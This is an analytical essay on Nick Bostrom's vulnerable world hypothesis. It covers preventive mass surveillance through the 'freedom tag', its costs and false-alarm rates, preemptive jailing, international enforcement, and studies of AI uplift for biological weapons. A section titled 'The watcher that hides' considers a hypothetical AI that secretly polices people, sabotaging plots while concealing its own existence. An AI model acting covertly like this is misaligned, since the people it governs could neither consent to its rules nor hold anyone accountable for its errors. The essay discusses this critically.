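# Preventive global policing in a vulnerable world, and whether it could be run in secret

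## The vulnerable world hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and defined it in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, published in the journal *Global Policy* in November 2019. Much of his worry is about technologies that would let a very few people do enormous damage. One remedy he considers is preventive policing, which means detecting and stopping a prohibited act before anyone carries it out. Taken to its limit, this means watching everybody all the time. Bostrom illustrates it with a wearable camera and microphone that he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag", and he concedes that whoever built such a system would hold the means of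 totalitarian control. A sufficiently capable AI might do the same policing without anyone knowing, which would change both the practical problem and the moral one.

### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest have been shades of gray (moderately harmful, or a mixed blessing). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, since nobody has chosen the balls with much care. People also cannot put a ball back by un-inventing what they have invented. He counts scientific ideas, institutional designs and ideologies as technologies, so a black ball need not be a weapon or even a machine.

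Bostrom admits that the urn metaphor is misleading in some ways. In the simple version, the colour of each ball comes as a complete surprise, whereas real inventors often have some idea of what they are about to pull out. The simple version also has only one hand in the urn, so he suggests imagining a crowd of prospectors all reaching in at once for gold and glory. This makes it much harder to see how anyone could decide to leave a particular ball alone.

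Bostrom's main example starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report in which Lord Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". This annoyed Szilard, who went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Making a bomb from the idea turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had taken only a battery, a metal object and some glass, a counterfactual he calls "easy nukes".

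In this version, Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing anything that leads towards the discovery. If he gives no reason, few of them will listen. If he gives the reason, he spreads the dangerous knowledge, and each person he tells may tell someone else. Keeping entirely quiet does not work either, because advances in physics will bring the discovery within reach of any inventive science student.

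Suppose Szilard gets Einstein's help, as he did in reality, and persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside secure government laboratories. Like Szilard, the government now cannot publish its reasons for the ban without creating an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Physics departments close, and some of the expelled students guess why. Somebody who knows the secret also reveals it. If each of 300 such people has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

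Some people might publish dangerous information on principle. Bostrom recalls that the American magazine *The Progressive* printed hydrogen bomb secrets in 1979 despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's writer, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from political challenge. The underlying complaint is that a government becomes dangerously unaccountable when it uses secret information to justify drastic measures. Bostrom mentions this only in an endnote, but the complaint is stronger when the measures are secret as well as the reasons.

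In Bostrom's optimistic scenario, the state bans glass and seizes batteries after a few cities have been destroyed. It enforces these measures with paid informants, raids on homes and on-the-spot execution for possession. In his pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has sunk too low for anyone to build another bomb. The knowledge of how to build one survives, so whoever rebuilds society faces the same threat.

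In *How civilization could destroy itself*, a 2019 conversation on the TED stage, the interviewer Chris Anderson put an objection to Bostrom: if nuclear explosions were that easy, they would have happened naturally and the Earth would never have been stable enough for life. Bostrom replied that some things, such as stacking ten blocks, are easy to do on purpose but never happen by chance. This seems right as far as it goes. A long quiet past is evidence against disasters that chance could have set off, but it is little evidence about ones that need somebody to assemble the parts.

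### The definition

The formal statement of the hypothesis is conditional twice over. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is Bostrom's name for today's world order, and he gives it three features:

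- **Limited capacity for preventive policing.** States lack surveillance and interception reliable enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to carry out illegal acts, in particular acts that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disfavour.
- **Limited capacity for global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states or protect global commons, above all where vital national security interests are at stake.
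- **Diverse motivations.** People and states act from the usual wide range of human motives. Many are substantially self-interested, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Those few are the "apocalyptic residual". Their reasons may include ideological hatred, revenge, delusion, an extortion plot gone too far, or curiosity about what would happen. Punishment does not deter them, so the rest of the argument is about prevention.

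"Devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade. As a share of population, a 15 per cent death toll is more than double that of the First World War, the Spanish flu and the Second World War combined. World GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression, and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom deliberately sets this threshold well below human extinction, because he wants to know whether staying in the present condition would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it. He thinks even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

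The hypothesis is conditional, so it could be true without civilization being doomed. Civilization might escape by changing one of the conditions, which would mean stopping technological development, changing people's motives, or building the missing capacity for policing and for governance. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing particular dangerous lines of work.

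Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a given black ball would need one culprit, hundreds or thousands, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual. At exactly one in a million, a world of eight billion people has 8,000 of them. Halving that to 4,000 saves the world only from technologies that need between 4,000 and 8,000 culprits. A factor of two is 0.3 of an order of magnitude, and the range from 1 to 8,000 covers 3.9 of them, so the risk falls by about 8 per cent. This figure depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude, which reflects ignorance of how many culprits would be needed and is not a finding.

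### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts black balls by who does the damage and why. Type 1 is the "easy nukes" case, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive the technology is, the less easy it has to be. If five semi-skilled people had to work for a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive, and the world might not count as vulnerable. If the same team could make a germ that kills billions in that time, the world would count as vulnerable, because a single success anywhere would be enough. If anyone can destroy a city, a few hundred people acting independently can ruin civilization, even though none of them could do so alone.

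In Type 2a, "safe first strike", powerful actors have both the means to devastate civilization and an incentive to use them. By the mid-1960s, each Cold War superpower could expect enough of its weapons to survive a surprise attack, largely thanks to submarines, so neither could hope to disarm the other by striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whoever struck first would have destroyed the other side and come through fairly well. In a crisis, each side would then have had reason to fear that the other was considering a first strike, and that fear could have led to war even if neither wanted one.

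In a Type 2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do a little harm, and the combined effect is disastrous. The example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to emissions than it really is, so they cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of about three.

Type 0 vulnerabilities lead to devastation by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a high-energy physics experiment starts a process that converts ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter, destroying the planet. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but calculations can be wrong. American scientists assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would contribute nothing, so they expected the 1954 test to yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. Bostrom limits Type 0 to cases of bad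 luck, in which the people responsible would have gone ahead even if they had been perfectly coordinated, because they mistakenly believed that the benefits outweighed the harms.

The types call for different remedies.

| Type | Who does the damage | Policing of individuals | Agreement between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | A few people whom punishment does not deter | Essential | Necessary where some states refuse to police |
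| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | A great many ordinary people and firms | Usually unnecessary | Essential where states would free-ride |
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Responsible people, by accident | No direct help | Useful only once somebody suspects the danger |

Policing can make Type 2a worse because states that control their own populations well are better at fighting each other. The bloodiest wars between states depended on modern taxation, conscription and propaganda. In most Type 2b cases the harm builds up slowly and visibly, so a government can penalize polluters afterwards and tolerate missing a few. Exceptions include an invention that lets criminal organizations grow much larger than they can now.

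Type 1 vulnerabilities require both remedies. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a single state that declined to watch its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it declined out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a state to a failed one that shelters pirates and terrorists. His definition of Type 0 implies that better coordination alone would not prevent the accident, and he claims only that policing and governance together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. The case for watching individuals therefore rests almost entirely on Type 1. A system that policed only private individuals, openly or in secret, would not reduce the danger of a nuclear first strike.

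### What Bostrom claims

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that on the available evidence it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He argues that the hypothesis gives us a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other considerations can outweigh. The strength of that reason, he writes, is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

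Bostrom does not give the probability. When Anderson asked him on stage how likely it was that we are doomed, he said that it depends on whom you ask and what you count as devastation, and called himself "a frightened optimist". He also says little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government. A short passage in the paper describes how surveillance could protect despots or help an intolerant majority impose its views, and how a captured world government might stay captured permanently. He leaves out the other drawbacks because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are minor. This is not enough to reach a policy verdict, and he does not claim to reach one.

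His reason is also narrower than a general case for state power. It supports the ability to suppress, with extreme reliability, acts that a very large majority very strongly condemns. It supports other forms of surveillance only insofar as they help create that ability. But he doesn't limit the means in the same way. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would be enough if one dominant superpower could impose a stabilization scheme on everyone else in an emergency, whether or not its methods were fully legitimate. By the same logic, the hypothesis doesn't require people to know who is protecting them, or even that they are being protected.

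Some critics of existential risk research think these hedges were lost when the argument reached a wider public, though others disagree. These critics think how readers interpret Bostrom matters more than what he meant. They object that he published the argument in a policy journal, under a box of "Policy Implications", and then made "turnkey totalitarianism" the centrepiece in interviews. The phrase refers to a complete system of total control that whoever holds it could quickly use for oppression.

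The charge is mostly wrong about the TED interview. The phrase never comes up. Asked whether ours is a vulnerable world, Bostrom says "It's hard to say", and towards the end he breaks in to stress that mass surveillance and global governance both carry "huge downsides" and "massive risks". He does not tell the audience what they are, though, and the freedom tag mostly gets a laugh. Bostrom and van der Merwe kept more of the substance in *How vulnerable is the world?*, a 2021 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. They repeat that the hypothesis may or may not be true, list the main dangers and decline to judge the balance. The critics single out the essay's closing sentence, which urges readers with influence over policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only way to stabilize civilization. The academic paper ends on almost the same sentence, so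 the popular version lost nothing there.

The critics have a stronger case with the podcast. Harris (2019), in *Will We Destroy the Future?*, lists "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" among the topics of his conversation with Bostrom. In the paper the phrase describes a risk of building the system, whereas in the episode summary it describes something the world may need. A one-line summary is weak evidence of what Bostrom said, but it shows how easily the warning can turn into a recommendation. The box in the journal has a similar weakness, because an official who read only the box would learn that a general defence against black balls requires worldwide real-time surveillance, but not that Bostrom leaves open whether any black balls exist.

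### The watcher that hides

Everyone in Bostrom's illustration knows about the freedom tag because everyone wears one. This makes it an acknowledged regime, meaning a monitoring system whose existence, purpose and rules are public, even if its targets and methods are not. If an AI could follow people's behaviour through devices they already own, the monitoring would not have to be acknowledged.

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined both arrangements in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, which describes twelve possible futures for humanity and AI. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarizes them. Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. The "protector god" is an almost all-knowing and all-powerful AI that promotes human happiness. It intervenes only in ways that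 preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny, and hides well enough that many doubt it exists.

Both of Tegmark's AIs do far more than police. A protector god limited to the task Bostrom has in mind would be a concealed watcher, an AI that monitors people and stops dangerous acts while hiding either its existence or this activity. For example, if someone set out to build a bomb, a crucial part might fail or a delivery might never arrive, and the would-be bomber would blame bad luck.

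One remaining question is whether such a watcher could stay hidden, since it would have to succeed almost every time, all over the world, against people trying not to get caught. Another is whether hiding it could be justified. A concealed watcher might be the only thing keeping people alive, but they could not consent to its rules or hold anyone accountable for its mistakes. Subjects of the benevolent dictator can at least learn the rules, object to them and complain when the AI gets something wrong.

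## How the freedom tag system would work

Most police work begins after somebody has committed a crime. Detectives look for the culprit, a court imposes a penalty, and the prospect of the penalty deters other people. Deterrence does not work on the apocalyptic residual, so Bostrom concludes that it would be inadequate against a sufficiently destructive technology even if the police were certain to catch every culprit. The police would make the arrest only after the culprit had destroyed a city.

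Preventive policing tries to stop the attempt itself, so it can work whatever the plotter wants or fears, as long as somebody intervenes in time. Faster punishment still comes after the act. *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), an essay on automated enforcement, compares the coming systems to speed cameras that could enforce any rule and fine people immediately. Instant fines might well improve driving, but they would do nothing about somebody who had just released a pathogen.

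Police forces already prevent some attacks, usually through targeted investigation. An informant, an odd purchase or a previous conviction draws attention to someone, and investigators then watch that person. The freedom tag system would instead watch everyone and identify suspects from what the cameras pick up. In Bostrom's scenario, the materials for an attack are things that everybody has, so buying them would not arouse suspicion.

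Bostrom writes that whether any of this could work depends on how long the destructive act takes to prepare, how visible the preparations are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent behaviour. Detection, the wait for an officer, the officer's review and the responders' journey must together take less time than the plotter needs to get from the first recognizable step to the point of no return. A five-person team that needs a year to build its weapon leaves plenty of time. In a case Bostrom calls "very easy nukes", anyone, however unskilled, can make a thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. That leaves a few hours at best, and for most of them the work may look like ordinary housework. Even so, he thinks it plausible that a state making full use of 2019 technology could already handle a considerable part of the Type 1 range.

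### From the tag to the arrest

Bostrom calls his illustration the "High-tech Panopticon", after Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which an unseen guard could look into any cell. Bentham's guard could not look into all of them at once. The prisoners were supposed to behave because somebody might be watching, which is deterrence again. In the high-tech version something really is watching everybody, all the time. It works like this:

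1. Everybody wears a tag around the neck, with microphones and cameras that point in several directions. People may take it off only where other sensors cover the space, which includes most indoor environments and motor vehicles.
2. The tag encrypts its video and audio and uploads them continuously to the cloud.
3. AI interprets the stream in real time, classifying the wearer's activities, hand movements, nearby objects and other cues.
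4. If it detects something suspicious, it relays the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", a vast office complex that never closes.
5. A "freedom officer" watches the feed on several screens and listens through headphones.
6. The officer may talk to the wearer through an audio link, to ask for an explanation or a better view.
7. The officer may also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone.
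8. If the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings, which Bostrom expects in only a small fraction of cases, the police may make an arrest or impose some other penalty.

Software always blurs intimate body parts. The system can also hide faces and name tags, and reveal them only when they are needed for an investigation. Other AI systems and human supervisors monitor everything the freedom officers do, to prevent abuse. Bostrom stresses that these details are only illustrative. Mixed-reality glasses could replace the necklace, for example, and the device could be useful enough that people would want one anyway.

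People could take the tag off indoors only where fixed sensors did the same job, so anyone without a camera in the bedroom would have to sleep wearing the tag. The cameras would also let the authorities get around encryption because, as Bostrom points out, they could watch what people type and what appears on their screens.

AI classification has advanced more than any other step since he wrote. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, notes that people can now ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language and get answers. According to *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, China has more than 600 million surveillance cameras, increasingly powered by AI. That is more than two cameras for every five residents. But a search tool only answers questions somebody thinks to ask, whereas the freedom tag has to raise the alarm by itself.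 It may also have to recognize something nobody has ever filmed, because a black ball is new by definition and there would be no recordings of earlier culprits to learn from.

The spoken contact and the repeated warnings suit misunderstandings better than plots. A hobbyist mending a torch can explain the battery and the piece of glass. A real bomber who hears a voice from the necklace learns that it is time to hurry. An officer who suspected the worst would presumably skip the conversation and send the drone. (A concealed watcher could not have the conversation at all without giving itself away.)

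### What it would cost

Bostrom writes that monitoring everyone in the world would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the annual cost per person fell to around US$140. He gives this figure as a price at which the system would be affordable, not as an estimate of what it would cost.

The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026, so the system would cost about $1.15 trillion a year. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projects world output of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates, which puts the cost at 0.91 per cent of output. At purchasing power parity, which allows for the lower prices in poorer countries, output is $222.8 trillion and the share falls to 0.52 per cent. The share stays below 1 per cent even with less favourable figures. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations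 projection of 8.3 billion people, and FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) gives the World Bank's figure of $118.4 trillion for 2025, which together yield 0.98 per cent.

When Bostrom published the claim, it was true only at purchasing power parity. World output in 2019 was $88.5 trillion at market rates in the IMF table, and 1 per cent of that would have paid for 6.3 billion people at $140 each, when about 7.7 billion were alive. Purchasing power parity is a better measure for the officers' wages, but it is the wrong one for most of this budget, because chips, cameras and data centres cost much the same everywhere. The world economy has since grown enough to make the claim true at market rates too, although part of that growth is inflation, so $140 buys less than it did.

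Nobody has shown that $140 a year would be enough. That is 38 cents a day to cover the tag, indoor sensors, transmission, storage, computing and staff. Hardware may not be the obstacle. 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* quotes Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, as saying that Oracle's body cameras cost $70, compared with perhaps $7,000 for a normal one. He was speaking offhand and promoting his company's product, but a $70 device that lasted three years would take only a sixth of the budget.

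Computing looks harder. If the whole 38 cents went on analysing one still image every ten seconds, leaving nothing for the tag, each image could cost no more than about a two-hundredth of a cent. Ten seconds is also a long gap for a system that is supposed to follow hand movements, and at one image a second the limit falls to a tenth of that amount. A cheap first filter that passed only unusual scenes to a better model would save a lot of money, but it could also miss a plot.

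Bostrom also says that at $140 the system would plausibly save money overall, even without counting any catastrophe it prevented. Many forms of crime would nearly disappear, which would remove much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. People might also trust one another more, which could help useful customs to grow. He doesn't estimate these savings, which would have to exceed $1.15 trillion a year for the system to save money.

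"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" suggests that the world might build the system in a crash programme after a frightening discovery, or might drift into it. In the second case, people would accept each new kind of monitoring because it is convenient or profitable, or because it prevents something that outrages them, such as child abuse. Authoritarian governments would also want it to suppress opposition. Eventually the world would be "just one more turn of the screw" away from full surveillance. Drift would make the $140 easier to reach, because people would already have bought much of the equipment for other reasons.

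### False alarms

The following illustration of the officers' workload again uses an apocalyptic residual of one person in a million, which is 8,200 people in a population of 8.2 billion.

Suppose the AI wrongly flags one person in 10,000 on any given day. The average wearer would have one false alarm every 27 years, though chemists and electricians would have them more often. Worldwide, the system would produce 820,000 false alerts a day. If an officer needs ten minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take about 17,000 eight-hour shifts every day.

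Staffing is therefore not much of an obstacle. With days off, 17,000 daily shifts need about 28,000 officers. At $50,000 a year each, they would cost $1.4 billion, or roughly a tenth of 1 per cent of the $1.15 trillion. Even if the AI were a hundred times worse and flagged one person in a hundred every day, the system would need fewer than three million officers, though people would have to explain themselves through the necklace three or four times a year on average.

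Officers would rarely see a real alert. Suppose each of the 8,200 plotters makes one attempt a year and the AI flags every attempt. That gives about 22 real alerts a day among 820,000 false ones, or one in 36,500. An officer who handles 48 alerts a shift would see a real one about once in 760 shifts, or roughly three and a half years of work. The rest would be false alarms, such as someone mending a torch, and few officers would keep giving each alert the full ten minutes.

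Missed plots matter more than wasted shifts. If the whole chain, from camera to rapid response unit, failed in 1 per cent of attempts, 82 plotters a year would succeed. With easy nukes that might mean 82 ruined cities. With a pathogen that kills billions, the first success would be enough. For a 95 per cent chance of a year without any success, the failure rate p would have to satisfy (1 − p)⁸²⁰⁰ = 0.95, which makes it about one in 160,000. The measured error rates of real prediction systems are far higher. To be 95 per cent confident that a system was reliable enough, testers would have to stage nearly half a million fake plots and see it catch every one, and even then real plotters might be cleverer than the testers.

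The obvious way to miss fewer plots is to have the AI flag more activity, but that would also produce more false alarms and leave more officers bored.

### The citizen panel

In an endnote, Bostrom suggests that ordinary people could do some of the monitoring. The system would anonymize any clip the AI flagged and send it to 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would be required to watch it and vote on whether it deserved further investigation. If at least 10 per cent of them voted yes, the authorities would receive the clip with the identities restored.

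This addresses one worry about the monitoring stations, because no single officer decides whose life the state looks into. The threshold of ten votes out of a hundred is deliberately low. If each panel member had only a 20 per cent chance of recognizing a real plot, and they judged independently, the panel would still forward 99.8 per cent of real plots. It would miss about 19 of the 8,200, which is too many if the plots involve a pathogen.

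The same low bar makes the panel very sensitive to how jumpy people are about innocent clips. The number of votes follows a binomial distribution if the members judge independently, so the chance of ten or more can be worked out exactly. Applied to the 820,000 daily false alerts, it gives:

| Chance that a member flags an innocent clip | Innocent clips that get ten or more votes | Innocent people exposed each day |
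|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.003 per cent | about 28 |
| 5 per cent | 2.8 per cent | about 23,000 |
| 10 per cent | 55 per cent | about 450,000 |

If each panel member is alarmed by 5 per cent of innocent clips, the panel removes more than 97 per cent of the false alarms, but at 10 per cent it removes less than half. People's suspicions would rise in the days after a real attack. It is also generous to assume that panel members' judgements are independent, since they all see the same clip and what looks sinister to one will probably look sinister to others. In the extreme case, where 5 per cent of innocent clips alarm everybody and the rest alarm nobody, the panel forwards 41,000 clips a day instead of 23,000.

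The panel also uses far more labour than the officers do. A hundred viewers for each of 820,000 clips makes 82 million viewings a day, or an average of one per person on Earth every hundred days. Whenever the AI caught a real plotter, a hundred strangers would watch somebody demonstrate the forbidden technique. This would do little harm if the technique were already common knowledge, as Bostrom supposes when he introduces the tag, but otherwise the panel would be an efficient way to spread it.

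### Jailing people in advance

Without a fully universal monitoring system, frightened states might adopt cruder measures. Bostrom's example is preemptive incarceration, in which the state would jail people whenever unreliable indicators suggested a greater than 1 per cent chance that they would attempt to destroy a city, or worse. He does not endorse this policy, but he expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter.

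With 8,200 plotters, that ratio would mean 820,000 innocent people in prison. This matches the number of daily false alerts only because both examples work out at one innocent person in 10,000, and an alert, unlike imprisonment, is over in ten minutes. If one person in 100,000 still plotted, instead of one in a million, there would be 8.2 million innocent prisoners.

The two figures Bostrom gives are consistent. If the indicators gave accurate probabilities, everyone in prison would have at least a 1 per cent chance of being a plotter, so there could be at most 99 innocent prisoners for each guilty one. But he calls the indicators unreliable, and even a ratio of a hundred to one would require remarkably good indicators. To find all 8,200 plotters while jailing only 820,000 innocent people, the state would need signs shown by every plotter but by only one innocent person in 10,000. If the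 signs missed half the plotters, 4,100 would remain free, however many innocent people the state jailed.

Bostrom mentions two gentler versions. The state could bar people it only weakly suspects from getting the equipment and materials they would need, which works only if those are scarcer than glass and batteries. Or it could replace prison with the tag, and require only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" to wear one. At $140 each, tags for all 828,200 people in the example would cost about $116 million a year, a ten-thousandth of the price of watching everybody. Most of the innocent people on the list would surely prefer a tag to a cell. But the tags would not restrain a plotter who is not on the list.

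The universal tag would be an enormous intrusion compared with the way most people live now, but it might look like the humane option compared with imprisoning 820,000 innocent people. In a world that had just lost several cities, voters would compare it with prison.

### The state that refuses

The estimates so far are for a world with a single jurisdiction. If states with 99 per cent of the world's population adopted the system, and it worked perfectly there, the other 1 per cent would still be 82 million people. At one in a million, 82 of them would belong to the apocalyptic residual. If the black ball is a pathogen that needs only one release to kill billions, perfect policing of the other 8.1 billion people would give very little protection.

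The 82 also include only people who already live there. Somebody from a monitored country who wanted to build the weapon would have good reason to move there. Even a country too small to have an apocalyptic citizen of its own could host one from abroad. Bostrom sees the same weakness in current controls on dangerous pathogens, where a lack of global coordination lets bad actors "shop around" for laxer rules.

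If one state refuses to take part, the harm this does depends on the weapon. A bulky bomb has to cross a border before it can destroy a foreign city, so the participating states could search everything leaving the refusing state, and most of the danger would fall on the people who had chosen to refuse. But a germ crosses borders inside travellers who don't know they are carrying it. Preventive policing against germs therefore needs global governance, with some body able to make every state take part.

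Some countries would refuse on principle, and others because of the cost. The $140 per person is under 1 per cent of output only as a world average. A country that produces $1,000 per person would have to spend 14 per cent of its output on watching its own people, so in practice rich countries would have to pay for poor countries' tags.

Bostrom doubts that states would agree in time. They have to explain the problem, negotiate, settle the details and win over holdouts, and by then an early supporter may have changed its mind. Decades of fear of nuclear war produced only limited disarmament. He acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent, since it dealt successfully with the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But those chemicals did their damage slowly, and a black ball might act faster. He writes that the time between a danger becoming obvious and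 the defence having to be ready could even be negative, for instance if governments could not explain the danger widely without spreading it.

A government could sign the agreement, tag its whole population and quietly exempt its own weapons laboratories. A faulty national system would also look just like a working one until it failed to stop someone. Whoever enforced the agreement would therefore need to test every country's system from the inside, which probably means having access to the tags' feeds.

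## Whether a vulnerable world requires watching everyone

Bostrom does not argue that the world should build the freedom tag. Anyone who wants to get from his hypothesis to that conclusion needs four premises:

1. Somebody will eventually invent a technology that lets individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
2. Somebody will use it for that.
3. Measures narrower than monitoring everyone will not stop them.
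4. Monitoring everyone would stop nearly all attempts.

If each of the four premises independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be 41 per cent. A 41 per cent chance of needing the tag to avoid devastation would still be alarming, so a critic has to do more than show that a premise is uncertain.

### Friendly worlds and recipes for ruin

Most people who work in science assume that research does good on the whole, and that local bans can deal with the exceptions. Governments banned leaded petrol, for example, but not the basic chemistry behind it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) turns this assumption into the "friendly world hypothesis", a rival to Bostrom's. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if they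 never leave the semi-anarchic default condition.

The two hypotheses could both be true. A technology that was sure to kill a fifth of humanity, but could never kill everyone, would make Bostrom's hypothesis true without making Nielsen's false. Nielsen accepts this and thinks of the two as ends of a range. He implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life, but now has doubts.

Nielsen thinks the crux is whether there are "recipes for ruin", meaning simple instructions for cheaply making something catastrophic. Some people feel instinctively that such recipes must exist, and others that they can't. He has also met many who would rather not discuss the question, which in practice means assuming a friendly world without defending that assumption.

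Expert instinct has a poor record here. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, predicted as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and burn with the oxygen, so somebody who understood the chemistry could set the planet's whole surface alight. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, and even if they work out, the example shows only that people could live in a vulnerable world without suspecting it.

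In his nuclear example, energy is a small part of the weapons' expense, since electricity equal to the energy of a one-kiloton explosion costs around $50,000 at wholesale prices. The design is not always the obstacle either. Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, said he knew of a crude bomb so simple that he refused to describe it. But it needed plutonium, which governments control. The lack of an ingredient has kept people safe even though the recipe exists, which is a point in favour of narrower measures.

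### AI and biological weapons

Bostrom's leading candidate for a black ball is a discovery in synthetic biology. AI developers similarly worry that their models might teach beginners to do what once took years of training. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a real laboratory.

The experiment's 153 participants had very little laboratory experience and were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Seventy-six were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Neither group received any training beyond laboratory safety and the general use of AI. The tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that carried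 a fluorescent protein.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

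This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also warn against treating the result as a worst case, because both the models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

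In Bostrom's argument, a technology is a black ball because of how easy it is in absolute terms, whether or not AI made it easy. The total number of beginners who succeeded therefore matters as well as the difference between the groups. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the core tasks, most of them without AI. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and ready-made DNA fragments, and they did the steps separately and in simplified form, so none of them showed that they could build a virus from start to finish.

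Developers' own assessments cover newer models. The AI company Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help somebody with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts that a team would need to develop a new weapon. In 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached only the lower threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic made the same judgment about the later Claude Fable 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

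These are informed judgements by people with access to the models, but a company is judging its own product against a threshold that it set and can change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, notes that Anthropic had narrowed the higher threshold to the single question of whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He finds this reasonable as the main scenario but worries about considering no others.

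Outside testers provide a partial check. In its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio examined OpenAI's latest flagship model, including an unreleased version without biological safeguards. It found the model highly capable, with mixed changes from its predecessors and no clear jump in capability. This is reassuring about how fast capabilities are changing, but less reassuring about how capable the model already is.

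Some of the most alarming figures concern only design. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI produces biological weapons"), in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, reports that a drug-discovery AI run in reverse generated 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Someone would still have to make and deliver them, and most of Hong's beginners failed at this kind of practical work. The same article says that quite a few scientists consider present safeguards sufficient.

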